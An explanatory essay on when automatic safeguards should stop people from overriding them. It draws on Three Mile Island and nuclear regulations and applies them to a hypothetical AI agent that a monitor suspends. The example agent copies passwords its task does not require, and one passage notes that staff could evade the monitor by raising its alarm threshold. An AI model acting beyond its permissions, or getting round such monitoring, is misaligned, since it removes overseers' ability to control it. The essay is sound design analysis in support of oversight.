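# When automated safeguards should lock out human intervention

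## What a lockout is, and the reactor accident that raised the question

A lockout is a design feature that prevents people from cancelling an automatic protective action for a set time, or until the system reaches a set state. Nuclear engineers have some of the oldest rules on the subject, and people who build and run AI systems now face the same design choice. (Factory maintenance crews use the same word for padlocking a machine's power supply while someone works on it, which is a different matter.)

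The choice is awkward because a lockout can block both harmful and helpful interventions. When an automatic safeguard acts correctly, a lockout stops a person from undoing its action by mistake. But when the safeguard acts without any danger present, or does something harmful, a person may be the only one able to correct it, and cannot do so while the lockout is in force.

### The terms

A safeguard is an automatic system that acts to prevent or limit harm. Most electric kettles contain one. If someone switches the kettle on with no water in it, a heat-sensitive switch in the base cuts the power to the heating element. The moment this happens is the actuation. The owner can press the kettle's main switch again straight away, but the kettle won't heat until the base has cooled. This is a lockout, and the cooling is its release condition, meaning whatever must be true before people get control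 back. The owner then fills the kettle and presses the switch, a deliberate step called the reset. An override is any action that cancels, weakens or reverses the cut-off while it is in force. The owner can't override this lockout without taking the kettle apart.

A worn switch may also cut the power to a kettle full of water. Engineers call an actuation spurious when there is no danger. A spurious actuation matters little in a kettle, because a kettle that is off is in a safe state, meaning a condition the system can stay in for the length of the lockout without serious harm.

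Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools, work on the company's servers. A monitoring program suspends the agent when it starts copying passwords that its task does not require. Staff cannot lift the suspension for 30 minutes. After that, an engineer can read the logs and, if satisfied, restart the agent. This lockout has the same parts as the kettle's, but choosing a safe state takes more thought. Most suspended agents can wait half an hour, but suspending one halfway through moving a customer database can do harm by leaving the database unusable for that time.

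In the example, staff can stop the agent whenever they like, before or after the monitor does. The lockout only prevents them from restarting it for 30 minutes. So "the staff cannot cancel it" describes something close to the opposite of a machine that nobody can switch off. The two are easier to confuse in a reactor, because the safeguard there is itself a running machine, a set of pumps, and a lock would stop operators from switching those pumps off. They could still shut down the core, which is the dangerous part, and the lock would only keep them from removing its cooling.

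### Unnecessary, forbidden, impossible

Rules about human action during an emergency come in three strengths, and people often run them together.

The weakest form of lockout makes human action unnecessary. The safeguard starts and does its job without any action from the control room, but an operator can still turn it off.

A stronger rule forbids the action by procedure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued one eight days after the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) required the owners of one make of reactor to ensure that operators did not override automatic safety actions, and that emergency water injection, once started by low pressure, stayed on for at least 20 minutes. The switches remained in place, so an operator who disobeyed or forgot could still stop the pumps. The follow-up, *Bulletin 79-06A*, kept the ban but made an exception for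 cases where leaving the safeguard running would itself make the plant unsafe. The operator has to judge when that exception applies.

Only the strongest rule, which makes the action physically impossible, is a lockout. The control circuit does not respond to the stop switch until the release condition holds, no matter what the operator believes or how good their reasons are.

The difference matters because each strength protects against a different failure. Automation that needs no help protects against errors of omission, in which the operator fails to take a needed action. It doesn't protect against errors of commission, in which the operator makes matters worse, for example by switching off a safeguard that the plant needs. A procedure protects against those only if the operator remembers the rule and believes that it fits the case. At Three Mile Island, the pumps started automatically,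 and the crew turned them down.

### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was a pressurized water reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox. In a reactor of this type, water circulates through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it from boiling although it is far hotter than 100°C. The water carries the core's heat to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer is connected to the reactor's circuit and holds water in its lower part and steam above. Operators control the pressure of the whole circuit through this steam, and they use the tank's water level to judge how much water the circuit holds.

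At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down within two seconds. With less heat leaving it, the reactor's water warmed and expanded, and the pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi). A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed. A few seconds later the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Decaying material in the fuel kept giving off heat, at first about 6 percent of the full-power amount, and that heat still had to be removed.

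The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the event, when the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi. It stuck open, and the reactor began losing cooling water through the top of the pressurizer.

Two minutes into the accident, when the pressure had fallen to about 1,600 psi, the safeguard automatically started two high-pressure injection pumps, which sent about 1,000 gallons a minute into the circuit. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. According to the preliminary chronology that the NRC attached to its bulletin, the crew also stopped the second pump at about ten and a half minutes, then restarted injection within a minute or two. For the next three hours the flow was too small or too intermittent to make up for the leak.

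In the first 100 minutes the circuit lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its water. That averages 320 gallons a minute, about a third of what the two pumps had been delivering when Frederick turned them down. The comparison is rough, since the circuit would have leaked faster at higher pressure. Still, if the crew had left the pumps on, the plant's owner would have had a minor problem instead of a ruined core.

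### Why the water level misled them

The gauge was probably working. The water in the pressurizer really was high, and it was high because the reactor was running short.

The boiling point of water falls with its pressure. The open valve was letting the pressure drop, and between five and six minutes into the accident the boiling point reached the temperature of the water in the circuit. The NRC put the readings at that moment at 1,350 psi and 584°F, which match the boiling point in steam tables. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor. Steam takes up far more room than water, so the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, where the gauge was. From then on, the level in the pressurizer could rise while the total amount of water in the circuit fell. That level shows how full the circuit is only when there is no steam elsewhere in it, and nothing on the panel showed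 the crew that steam had formed in the reactor.

Their training had taught them to fear the opposite danger. If water fills the whole circuit, including the pressurizer, the steam cushion disappears, which operators call "going solid". Water hardly compresses, so in a solid system a little extra water or warmth raises the pressure steeply and may break pipes or valves. The crew had learned to keep the pressurizer level within limits to prevent this, and they followed that training when they saw the level climbing fast with two large pumps running. Frederick later testified that the rising level had made him think too much water was being injected and the system was about to go solid. The crew even began to drain water from the circuit through a separate line.

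Habit may have contributed to the mistake. The NRC found that crews at Babcock & Wilcox plants had a practice of switching injection pumps on by hand after a reactor shutdown to restore the pressurizer level. An operator with that experience would see injection as a way to correct the level, and would naturally take a high level to mean that the pumps had added enough water.

Other instruments pointed to the leak, and for each one the crew had an explanation that fitted what they already believed.

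| What the crew saw | What they took it to mean | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's panel light went off | The valve had shut | The power that opened the valve had gone off; the valve was stuck open |
| The pressurizer level was high | The circuit held too much water | Steam in the reactor was pushing water into the pressurizer |
| The pipe below the relief valve was hot, up to 285°F | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening, on a pipe that always ran warm | Steam and water were still pouring through |
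| The reactor's circulation pumps shook violently | The pumps might break | The pumps were moving steam mixed with water |

The last of the harmful decisions was a response to the shaking. At 5:14 a.m. the crew shut down two of the four circulation pumps to protect them from damage, and 27 minutes later they shut down the other two. That ended the forced flow of water through the core, and steam in the pipes prevented natural circulation. At 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the stuck valve had opened, the operators closed a backup valve below it, but full injection did not resume until about 7:20, and then for only 18 minutes. By that time as much as two thirds of the twelve-foot core had been above the water, and parts of it had probably reached 3,500 to 4,000°F.

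### The warning from Davis-Besse

Much the same thing had happened before at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio. On 24 September 1977 the plant lost the water supply to a steam generator, and the relief valve opened and stuck open. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators stopped the injection pumps. According to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, the plant and its crew behaved for the first twenty minutes almost exactly as those at Three Mile Island later did. The two events diverged when Derivan realised what was wrong.

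Bert Dunn, who managed emergency cooling analysis at Babcock & Wilcox, attributed the good outcome to the reactor's condition rather than to the crew. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), a memo of 9 February 1978 to the company's licensing manager, he pointed out that the circuit kept losing water during the 20 to 30 minutes without injection, while the pressurizer showed a high level. Davis-Besse had been running at very low power on almost fresh fuel, so the core gave off little leftover heat. At full power, with more heavily used fuel, he thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

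He proposed a rule. Operators should be free to stop high-pressure injection in two situations only:

- The low-pressure injection system has taken over, is delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps can, and has done so steadily for 10 minutes.
- The pressure is back at its normal operating value (2,200 or 2,250 psi, depending on the plant) and the water leaving the core is no hotter than normal (605 or 630°F).

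These must be alternatives, because the low-pressure pumps can deliver water only after the pressure has fallen far below normal. The second works because water at 2,200 psi boils at about 650°F. At that pressure, water no hotter than 630°F cannot boil in the main circuit, so the pressurizer level can again be trusted. Dunn also wanted the level to be at least normal, but did not consider that sufficient by itself. He explained that he had not set a fixed number of minutes because the moment at which the pumps catch up with the core's heat depends on the pressure, and they may later fall behind again.

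Under this rule, the pumps at Three Mile Island clearly should have stayed on. When Frederick reached for the switch, the pressure was below 1,600 psi, at least 600 psi short of the required value, and the low-pressure system was not running. But Dunn had asked for a change to written procedures, not to the wiring, and by the time of the accident thirteen months later, no such instruction had reached the crew.

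### Panic or a wrong picture

Whether a lock would have saved the core, and what sort of lock, depends on why the crew did what they did.

There is some evidence that the operators were overwhelmed. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and Craig Faust, the other operator at the panel, said afterwards that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Fourteen seconds in, an operator missed two lights, one hidden under a maintenance tag, that showed closed valves in the emergency water supply to the steam generators. People make more mistakes under stress, and a temporary lockout would give them time to settle.

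The cut in injection looks different, though. Frederick had a reason for it that followed from his training and that his colleagues shared. A crew at another plant had done the same thing eighteen months earlier. The mistake also outlasted any panic. From about twenty minutes to an hour into the accident, the readings held steady at roughly 1,015 psi and 550°F, which again matched the boiling point of water, but nobody concluded that the coolant was boiling. George Kunder, the plant's technical superintendent, arrived at 4:45 and saw at once that he had never met a high level combined with a low pressure before. He did not work out what it meant either. On this evidence, the crew reasoned soundly enough from a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition, and the alarms made that misunderstanding harder to correct.

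A short delay does little to help people in that position. Derivan needed about twenty minutes to understand what was happening. At Three Mile Island, the crew would still have been sure after a twenty-minute timer ran out that the circuit was too full, and they would then have cut the flow. A ban in the procedures might not have stopped them even that long if it had included the later exception for unsafe conditions, because they believed they were preventing an unsafe condition. Dunn's conditions would have stopped them, because those conditions depended on pressure and temperature rather than on the crew's opinion or the level gauge alone.

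Operators are sometimes right to stop injection early. At Salem-1, a reactor in New Jersey, the system had an unexpectedly large number of unneeded injections. The NRC reported in 1978 that operators there had ended them after 2 to 4½ minutes. This was good practice, because there was no leak to make up for and each injection sent cold water into hot metal. Frederick cut the flow after about two and a half minutes, and at his plant the result was ruinous. A lock would have prevented him from stopping injection, but it would also have prevented the operators at Salem-1 from doing so.

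The decision to lock therefore has to proceed in steps. The designer first decides which actions to block, since a lock on the pumps alone would still have let the crew at Three Mile Island drain the circuit through another line. The designer then estimates how long people need before they can act reliably, how often they would cancel a safeguard that is right, and how often the safeguard itself is wrong. The designer compares the risks of those two errors to decide whether to lock and for how long, and only then designs the lock and its release. The steps are the same for an AI agent, but there is far less operating history to base the estimates on, and the lock must also satisfy the law and the demand that people stay in control.

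## Deciding which human actions to block and which to leave open

A designer should block only the actions that would undo the safeguard's work. At Three Mile Island, a lock that could have saved the core would have left most of the controls usable. Locking every control would also have stopped the crew from closing the backup valve, which was a useful step.

### The British and European rules

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says that staff at a nuclear plant should be unable to "negate a correct safety system action", but able to start safety functions and to do whatever is necessary when something threatens safety. This is guidance rather than law, and appears in paragraph 404 of ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020), which inspectors use to judge a plant's design. A consultation draft of the next edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear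 facilities* (2026), keeps the wording and advises inspectors to look for an overall balance of safety instead of applying each principle rigidly.

One sentence is too little to build a circuit from. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for the same inspectors, breaks it into conditions:

- Operators may start a safeguard by hand before the automatic system does, provided this does not impair the safeguard's correct action overall.
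- If the safeguard fails, or performs too weakly, when the danger signal calls for it, nothing should prevent operators from restoring it or from bringing the plant to a safe state another way.
- While the safeguard is working and the danger signal persists, operators should have no means of disabling or weakening it.

The ban on disabling covers roughly the first 30 minutes, when people are most likely to make mistakes. At Three Mile Island, the pressure was still well below the 1,600 psi at which injection starts half an hour later, and the pumps were working. Under ONR's conditions, the stop switch would have had no effect when Frederick reached for it. At Salem-1, where there was no leak, the same conditions would have let the crew stop injection as soon as the signal cleared.

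Requirement E10.9 of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021) requires designers to minimise the likelihood that operators defeat the protection system during normal running and the upsets expected in a plant's lifetime. But the system also "shall not prevent operators from taking correct actions if necessary" in a design basis accident, one of the rarer and more serious accidents that the plant must be able to withstand. ONR's guide quotes only the sentence about correct actions, to support letting operators repair a failed safeguard.

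The British rule requires that operators be unable to negate the safeguard in design basis accidents, whereas WENRA asks designers only to make that unlikely. A lock that follows the British rule would be in force during the same accidents in which WENRA protects operators' freedom to act, so a designer can satisfy both rules only if the lock never blocks a correct action.

### Telling a correct action from a mistake

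Both rules depend on knowing which actions are correct, which a control circuit can't determine. Investigators can work this out afterwards, but during the accident the circuit receives only measurements and switch positions. The operators' confidence isn't a reliable guide either, since the crew at Three Mile Island were confident in actions that turned out to be wrong.

ONR's conditions avoid this problem by replacing "correct" with two facts that instruments can measure: whether the danger signal is still present and whether the safeguard is working. If the pressure is low and a flow meter shows 1,000 gallons of water a minute entering the reactor, the stop switch has no effect. If the meter instead shows almost no flow, the switch works, because the operators may need to stop the pump, open a valve that someone left shut, and restart the pump. Without the flow reading, the circuit could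 not distinguish this repair from an attempt to cancel the safeguard, because both begin with someone pressing "stop".

These two facts are an imperfect substitute. A broken sensor can keep the danger signal on when there is no danger, and the lock then prevents people from stopping a safeguard that isn't needed. The signal can also clear too early, so the measurement that starts a safeguard may not be good enough to release it. At 1,900 psi, a lock tied to the 1,600 psi starting signal would already have released, while Dunn's rule, which required a return to normal pressure, would have kept the pumps running.

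People can also defeat a safeguard without touching its controls. When the crew at Three Mile Island drained water through a separate line, they would have said they were dealing with a threat to safety, which paragraph 404 allows. But the designer has to classify actions by their effect. Draining removed water from the circuit while injection was adding it, so draining should be blocked for as long as the danger signal lasts. Changing the safeguard's settings is another way around a lock. The ONR draft says that nobody should have a ready means of altering a safety system's configuration, logic or data, except through secured arrangements for maintenance and testing. The equivalent for an AI agent suspended by a monitoring program would be a staff member leaving the suspension in place but raising the monitor's alarm threshold so that the monitor won't suspend the agent again.

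Leaving repair open is useful only if operators can see that something needs repair. ONR therefore asks for a clear and direct way to confirm whether the safeguard is needed, whether it has operated correctly, and whether conditions have exceeded what it can handle. The relief valve's misleading panel light at Three Mile Island would have failed this requirement.

ONR applies the British rule (paragraph 404) to design basis accidents but not to severe accidents, which go beyond what the designers planned for. In a severe accident, operators may have to improvise, and a lock based on the original plan could get in their way.

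### Running to completion

American rules instead mainly ensure that a protective action, once started, finishes. The principle comes from IEEE 279, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Travers (1999) explained to the NRC's commissioners in *Amendment to SECY-98-294* that the standard defines a protective function as everything from sensing a condition to the "initiation and completion of the protective action". IEEE later withdrew the standard and replaced it with IEEE 603, which keeps the basic criteria. According to the NRC, the standard a plant must meet depends mainly on when it got its licence.

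Some actions have a clear end. A reactor trip, the rapid shutdown in which control rods drop into the core, is complete when the rods are in. Completion is harder to define for injection, because the pumps could in principle run for days. It could mean that the pumps have started, that the core is safe, or that the plant is back to normal.

IEEE 603 required a deliberate act by an operator to return a safeguard to normal, and some of those voting on the 1980 edition asked whether this ruled out a safeguard that stops by itself. *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986) reports that the committee changed the text to separate controlling a protective action from returning the system to normal. Control, which includes ending the action, may be automatic and sometimes has to be. For example, if a safeguard keeps an emergency tank full, its pump can stop when the tank is full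 and start again when the level drops without human help, but the safeguard stays in its emergency mode until a person takes it out. Under a similar rule in the ONR draft, safety actions and their alarms should not reset themselves, even if the original fault has gone away.

Designers use a seal-in to ensure that an action finishes once it starts. The seal-in holds the command after the signal that caused it has disappeared. Without one, a pressure reading that recovered for a second could cut the action short. NRC (2007) instructs its reviewers to check the logic diagrams for seal-ins.

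A seal-in is weaker than a lockout because it keeps an action from lapsing by accident, but a person may still be able to end the action deliberately. The crew at Three Mile Island cut the flow deliberately, so the completion principle alone would not have stopped them.

The NRC has gone further for digital control rooms, where one workstation may be able to control many pieces of safety equipment. Reactors have several separate sets of this equipment, called divisions, so that one failure cannot disable them all. The NRC's interim guidance, *DI&C-ISG-04* (2009), says that a safety command that puts equipment into its safe state takes priority over all others, and that nothing from outside the division may interrupt a protective action before it is complete. An outside workstation may reset the command only if the safety system has determined that the protective action is complete and the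 plant's owner can show that the system has all the information it needs to determine this. If this decision requires human judgement, the operator must reset the command from controls inside the division, because an outside workstation would offer no protection against an accidental or inappropriate reset.

An action is complete when it has achieved its safety function. If measurements can show whether it has, a machine may make that decision. Otherwise, a person makes it from the proper controls.

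Completing a safety action can also take priority over protecting the equipment that performs it. Pumps and similar machines usually have devices that switch them off when a fault appears. The NRC's *Issue 110* describes how, after an emergency actuation, the plant's logic keeps only a few essential devices active and bypasses the rest, so that they only raise an alarm. This risks losing a pump to protect the core. The crew at Three Mile Island made the opposite choice when they shut down the circulation pumps to save them from damage.

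### Six kinds of action

These rules leave most human actions open. The table applies them to the reactor's injection pumps and to the suspended AI agent.

| Human action | Injection pumps | Suspended agent | Block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Starting injection before the automatic signal | Suspending the agent before the monitor does | No. People may notice danger before the sensors do |
| Strengthen | Starting an extra pump | Withdrawing the agent's passwords as well | No, unless the addition interferes with the safeguard |
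| Repair | Opening a valve that should have opened | Stopping a program that the suspension missed | No. The safeguard isn't working, so there is no correct action to protect |
| Weaken | Reducing the flow, or draining the circuit | Giving back some of the agent's access | Yes, while the danger signal persists and the safeguard works |
| Cancel | Stopping the pumps | Lifting the suspension | Yes, on the same conditions |
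| Restart | Bringing the reactor back to power | Letting the agent resume its task | Yes, until someone has shown that it is safe |

Starting a safeguard is the human action with the strongest case for being left open. WENRA requires operators to bring a plant to a safe and stable state without delay if they cannot confirm that it is within its limits or if they see it behave unexpectedly. Doubt alone is therefore enough reason to start a safeguard, but not to stop one.

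A manual start must activate the whole safeguard, because a partial start could be worse than none if the crew believed it was complete. In the early 1970s some people argued that operators could start a safeguard by working the switches of its individual parts. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American reactors before the NRC, rejected this, pointing out that those switches would not start the supporting systems, put the valves in the right positions or run the steps in the right order (AEC, 1973). It asked for easily reached controls that do everything the automatic system does.

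The American and British rules differ on whether someone can cancel a safeguard they started manually. The AEC wanted a manual start to run to completion, just like an automatic one. ONR bans disabling a safeguard only when there is a danger signal, so someone who starts one on a hunch, without a signal, could apparently stop it. The British rule seems better for an AI agent, because staff might hesitate to suspend the agent if every manual suspension lost the company 30 minutes of work.

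Cancelling and restarting are separate steps in a reactor, since stopping the injection pumps does not restart the chain reaction. Lifting the agent's suspension may do both at once. A designer can separate the steps, for example by letting staff reopen the agent's files and logs while the agent itself stays off. After an unplanned shutdown, WENRA requires a plant to stay out of service until someone has shown that returning it to service is safe, rather than for a set number of minutes.

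Designers have to allow for legitimate cancellations. When operators cool a reactor down for maintenance, they deliberately lower the pressure, and the safeguard would respond as if there were a leak. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, operators of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor can block the low-pressure signal for a cooldown, but only once the pressure is below a set value, and the signal later unblocks automatically. They can start the safeguards at any pressure, using either of two controls.

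Designers can also discourage a cancellation without blocking it. NASA's requirements for safety-critical software allow overrides but require at least two independent actions by an operator. This soft limit guards against accidental overrides, but probably not against a crew who are sure they are right.

### Whether there is a safe state, and how long it lasts

The table lists candidates for a lock. Before locking any of them, the designer should ask what happens if the safeguard is wrong and nobody can undo its action. This includes asking whether the system has a state it can stay in for the whole lock without serious harm, and what has to keep working while it is there.

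The decision is easiest when stopping is always safe. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who can respond to any of a small number of faults by stopping the crane. A lock that kept the crane stopped for ten minutes would only delay work by ten minutes, as long as the load was not hanging over anyone.

A reactor trip comes close to this. WENRA expects the rods to stop the chain reaction within four to six seconds, and the reactor can then stay shut down for months. But the fuel keeps producing heat, so WENRA also requires a way to remove it that still works after both a single equipment failure and the loss of outside power. Batteries have to last until someone can recharge them or bring in another supply. A lock on restarting a reactor therefore does little harm, provided it leaves people free to restore cooling and power.

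The injection pumps need a separate rule because they protect the plant by running. When there is no leak, as at Salem-1, they can run for a while but not indefinitely, so there must be a way to release any lock that keeps them running.

Some equipment has no single safe state. One example in the NRC guidance is a valve in the pipe that carries backup water through the wall of the containment building to the steam generators. In some accidents the valve must be open to let the water in, and in others it must be closed to seal the building. No fixed ranking of commands is right for every case, so the NRC left the choice to specialists in the plant's systems. The same problem arises when controls fail. NRC reviewers expect a failed trip system to shut the reactor down, but they accept that the equipment in many other safeguards will stay as it was.

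An aircraft in flight is an even harder case because it cannot stop, and even steady, level flight lasts only as long as something keeps controlling it. A wrong automatic action becomes dangerous sooner when the aircraft is low. An aircraft that is 2,000 feet up and descending at 4,000 feet a minute reaches the ground in 30 seconds. If a safeguard wrongly caused that descent and locked the pilots out for a minute, the aircraft would crash before they could intervene. Pilots need to be able to cancel such an action immediately, even though they will sometimes cancel a correct one.

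A paused software agent usually resembles the reactor more than the aircraft. It can wait for days without changing, but work it has started may continue. It may have scheduled a job for midnight, rented servers that are still running, or given instructions to other agents that nobody has paused. The designer has to decide which of these the suspension should also stop, and leave staff free to deal with the others. If the agent was controlling something that can't be left alone, such as a building's ventilation, pausing the agent is safe only if a person or a simpler controller takes over.

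The time limit can be short. Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose agent was suspended while moving a customer database, can manage without the database for only ten minutes. A 30-minute lock then fails the test. The designer could shorten the lock, or let staff finish the move by hand while the agent stays suspended. It may be better to change the state in which the agent stops. NASA requires that when software ends a safety-critical function, it leaves the system in a known safe state. For the agent, this would mean completing or reversing the step in progress before the suspension takes effect, so that the database is usable again. That works only if the step in progress isn't the dangerous one, because an agent that is copying passwords, for example, has to stop at once.

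## Estimating how long people need before they can act reliably

The safe state has to last as long as the lock, so the designer needs to know roughly how long the lock should last. A natural starting point is the time people need to work out what is happening and choose the right response. Nuclear regulators have long used a figure of about 30 minutes. It comes from rules about the grace period, the time after an actuation during which the design must not depend on human action.

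### The 30-minute rules

ONR expects safeguards against fast-developing faults to start automatically and then work for about 30 minutes without human help. WENRA uses the same figure for reactors. If a design needs an operator to act sooner, WENRA expects the plant's owner to justify this, write a clear procedure for it and have crews practise it regularly in a full simulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant, where someone may have to walk to a valve, but only as examples. It expects analysts to justify and validate the times for each reactor design.

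The rules also differ on when the period begins. WENRA counts from the initial event, such as a pipe break, while ONR counts from when the operators learn that a safeguard is needed. The two are often close together, but if a small leak takes 12 minutes to set off an alarm, a 30-minute period ends 18 minutes after the alarm under WENRA's rule and 30 minutes after it under ONR's. ONR's version is the better measure of thinking time, because operators can't start diagnosing a fault until they know about it. Engineers sometimes don't specify a starting point. In January 2008, a reviewer of an industry paper repeatedly had to ask what its "30 minutes" ran from, according to comments in the NRC's files.

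Unlike a lockout, a grace period leaves operators free to press any switch. It restricts the designer, who may not rely on human action during the first 30 minutes. Britain has both, since ONR also wants to prevent operators from disabling a working safeguard during roughly the same period. If a plant needs no human action for 30 minutes, a 30-minute lock cannot block an action its safety depends on, but a longer lock might.

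This reassurance covers only the accidents that the designers analysed, and only if the safeguard works. It also doesn't cover everything useful that people might do. In the 1970s, the American Nuclear Society (ANS) paper *Criteria for safety-related operator actions* separated required actions, which the plant's design relies on, from optional actions, which may improve a safeguard's performance but aren't needed for an acceptable outcome, and unplanned actions, which may help in situations that nobody foresaw. The grace period ensures only that no required action falls within it. Stopping an unneeded injection early, as the crews at Salem-1 did, is useful but not required.

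### What the 30 minutes rest on

ONR bases the figure on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation, and that the risk of error falls as they get more time to reach a considered decision. ONR states that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of the time operators need. Such an analysis would give different answers depending on the event, the plant's design and the support its operators have.

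The rule is mainly meant to make designers install equipment large enough to work without human help. For example, pumps that deliver 1,000 gallons a minute need a 30,000-gallon supply to last the 30-minute period without anyone switching tanks.

Thirty minutes is a sensible basis for sizing a tank, but it is weak evidence of how long people need to act reliably. The premise implies that a crew will usually make fewer mistakes at minute 40 than at minute 4. We can't infer from it how many they will still make or how quickly the risk falls. ONR warns inspectors that available time is never the only influence on operators' performance, and may not be the main one. Training, procedures and the layout of the controls also matter.

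ONR doesn't apply the 30-minute figure everywhere. Analysts who estimate the overall probability of accidents use realistic times instead of a cautious minimum. The rule also doesn't cover severe accidents. The owner of a simpler facility, with fewer possible faults, may argue for a shorter period. The period applies only once per event, so new information an hour later doesn't start another 30 minutes, but the owner must still show that people have enough time for each later task.

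### The American attempt to set times by type of accident

American engineers tried to be more specific. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), a standard known as ANS-58.8, used timing tests to decide whether operators could start or control a safeguard by hand or whether the designer had to automate it. Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues (1984), in *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, described how the tests worked in a draft of the standard:

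1. Find the time from the start of the event to the point at which the plant would exceed a design limit.
2. Subtract the time that the safeguard's equipment needs to take effect.
3. Subtract the time before the first alarm.
4. Check that the remainder is long enough for a fixed margin, during which the designer assumes no useful action, followed by the action itself.

The draft set the margin at 5 minutes for faults of moderate frequency, 10 minutes for infrequent ones, and 20 minutes for the rare and severe accidents at the edge of what the plant must withstand. For the most common group, it added one minute for operators to understand a simple reading and decide what to do, plus time to work the switches. Suppose a plant will reach its limit after 20 minutes, the equipment needs 4 minutes to take effect, and the alarm sounds after 1 minute. The operators then have 15 minutes. That is enough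 for a common fault but less than the 20-minute margin for a rare accident, so the designer would have to automate the safeguard against the rare accident.

The margins grew with the severity of the accident because the drafters expected rare accidents to be more stressful and less familiar. The draft implied that an operator does nothing useful during an initial period of shock, then diagnoses the event, takes a first corrective action, and finally takes further actions under less stress.

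Researchers in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory programme that included Kozinsky and colleagues tested this on training simulators. In one series, 24 crews from three electricity companies faced up to ten simulated faults at a boiling water reactor, and the researchers recorded how long each crew took to make its first correct move. For six of the faults, they estimated that 95 percent of crews would make that move within 70 seconds. For the other four, the times were between 5 and 6½ minutes, and two of these were longer than the 5-minute margin that the draft allowed.

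In these exercises, the type of accident explained little of the difference in response times, and clear information mattered more. Crews responded fastest to damaged fuel, which belonged to the group with the 20-minute margin. The estimated time for 95 percent of crews to respond was 22 seconds, because the alarms were specific and the response was straightforward. A failed relief valve took nearly six minutes because an operator had to leave the main panel and read a temperature recorder at the back to find out which valve had opened.

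Both results need some caution. The crews knew they were in a simulator, so the exercises could not show how much real fear slows people down. The exercises also measured how soon a crew starts to respond, often from memory. Deciding that a safeguard is unnecessary takes more than starting to respond, because the crew has to be confident that the danger the safeguard is responding to does not exist. Kozinsky and colleagues concluded that time alone was an inadequate test because, although too little time may guarantee failure, "sufficient time alone will not guarantee reliable operation".

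### From fixed times to a time for each action

According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a 1991 conference paper, the committee responsible for the standard reviewed newer industry data to see whether the timing tests needed revision. The next edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), still set minimum intervals, and NRC staff proposed to endorse it.

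In *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.164* (ACRS, 1995), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) opposed the minimum times. It found no technical basis for them and said that a comparison with simulator results did not show they were suitably conservative. Three members added that the staff had relied partly on experiments that had not been independently peer reviewed and whose data the staff had not seen. A year later, the NRC tried again with *Draft Regulatory Guide; Issuance, Availability* (1996), endorsing the same edition and asking the public to comment on the committee's objections.

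The NRC eventually decided against a time rule for choosing which operator actions to automate, which its staff had been considering since 1978. The NRC's *Item B-17* records that the staff closed the question with no new requirements, on the grounds that better training, simulators matched to each plant, improved emergency procedures and plant-by-plant risk studies had dealt with the concern. In *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (ACRS, 2000), the committee agreed with this approach but wanted to see the staff's evaluation of the 1994 standard before any endorsement.

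Meanwhile, American practice had started to shift towards evidence about particular tasks. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) treated the times in the 1984 edition as reasonable estimates, but let owners use other times if they based them on an analysis that considered human performance. The notice repeated the standard's rule that a designer may leave an action to an operator only if one wrong manipulation cannot push the plant past its limits. Reviewers also considered the route an operator would walk, the heat or radiation in the area, and how long it would take to recover from a mistake.

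One case in the notice involved Salem-2, the sister of Salem-1. After a leak there, operators would have to switch the emergency pumps from a storage tank to water recirculating inside the plant before the tank ran low. The approved method involved more than ten manual steps. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small leak. The NRC found that the owner lacked adequate evidence for the hardest case, in which a valve failed to close by itself. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews' trial runs left out the extra steps it would have required. The owner's analysis also ignored mistakes that operators might plausibly make.

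The current edition of the standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), covers how to identify the actions that have a time limit, and how to calculate, validate, track and document the time for each. The times need tracking because a change in equipment or procedure can make an old figure wrong, as happened at Salem-2. The designer of a lock can take the same approach and time people on the actual decision to cancel, instead of using the 30-minute figure from reactors.

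### A worked time line

ONR uses a timeline to check whether operators have enough time to act. The figures below are invented and describe a safeguard that operators have to start by hand.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The plant needs the safeguard |
| 1 | An alarm alerts the operators |
| 19 | They have diagnosed the problem and are ready to act |
| 31 | The designer may start to count on them to act |
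| 37 | They finish the action |
| 45 | The safeguard must be running by now to bring the plant to a safe state |

The operators are ready at minute 19, but the designer may not assume that they act before minute 31, which is 30 minutes after the alarm. This leaves a 12-minute margin in case diagnosis takes longer than estimated. The action takes 6 minutes and ends at minute 37, leaving another 8-minute margin before the deadline.

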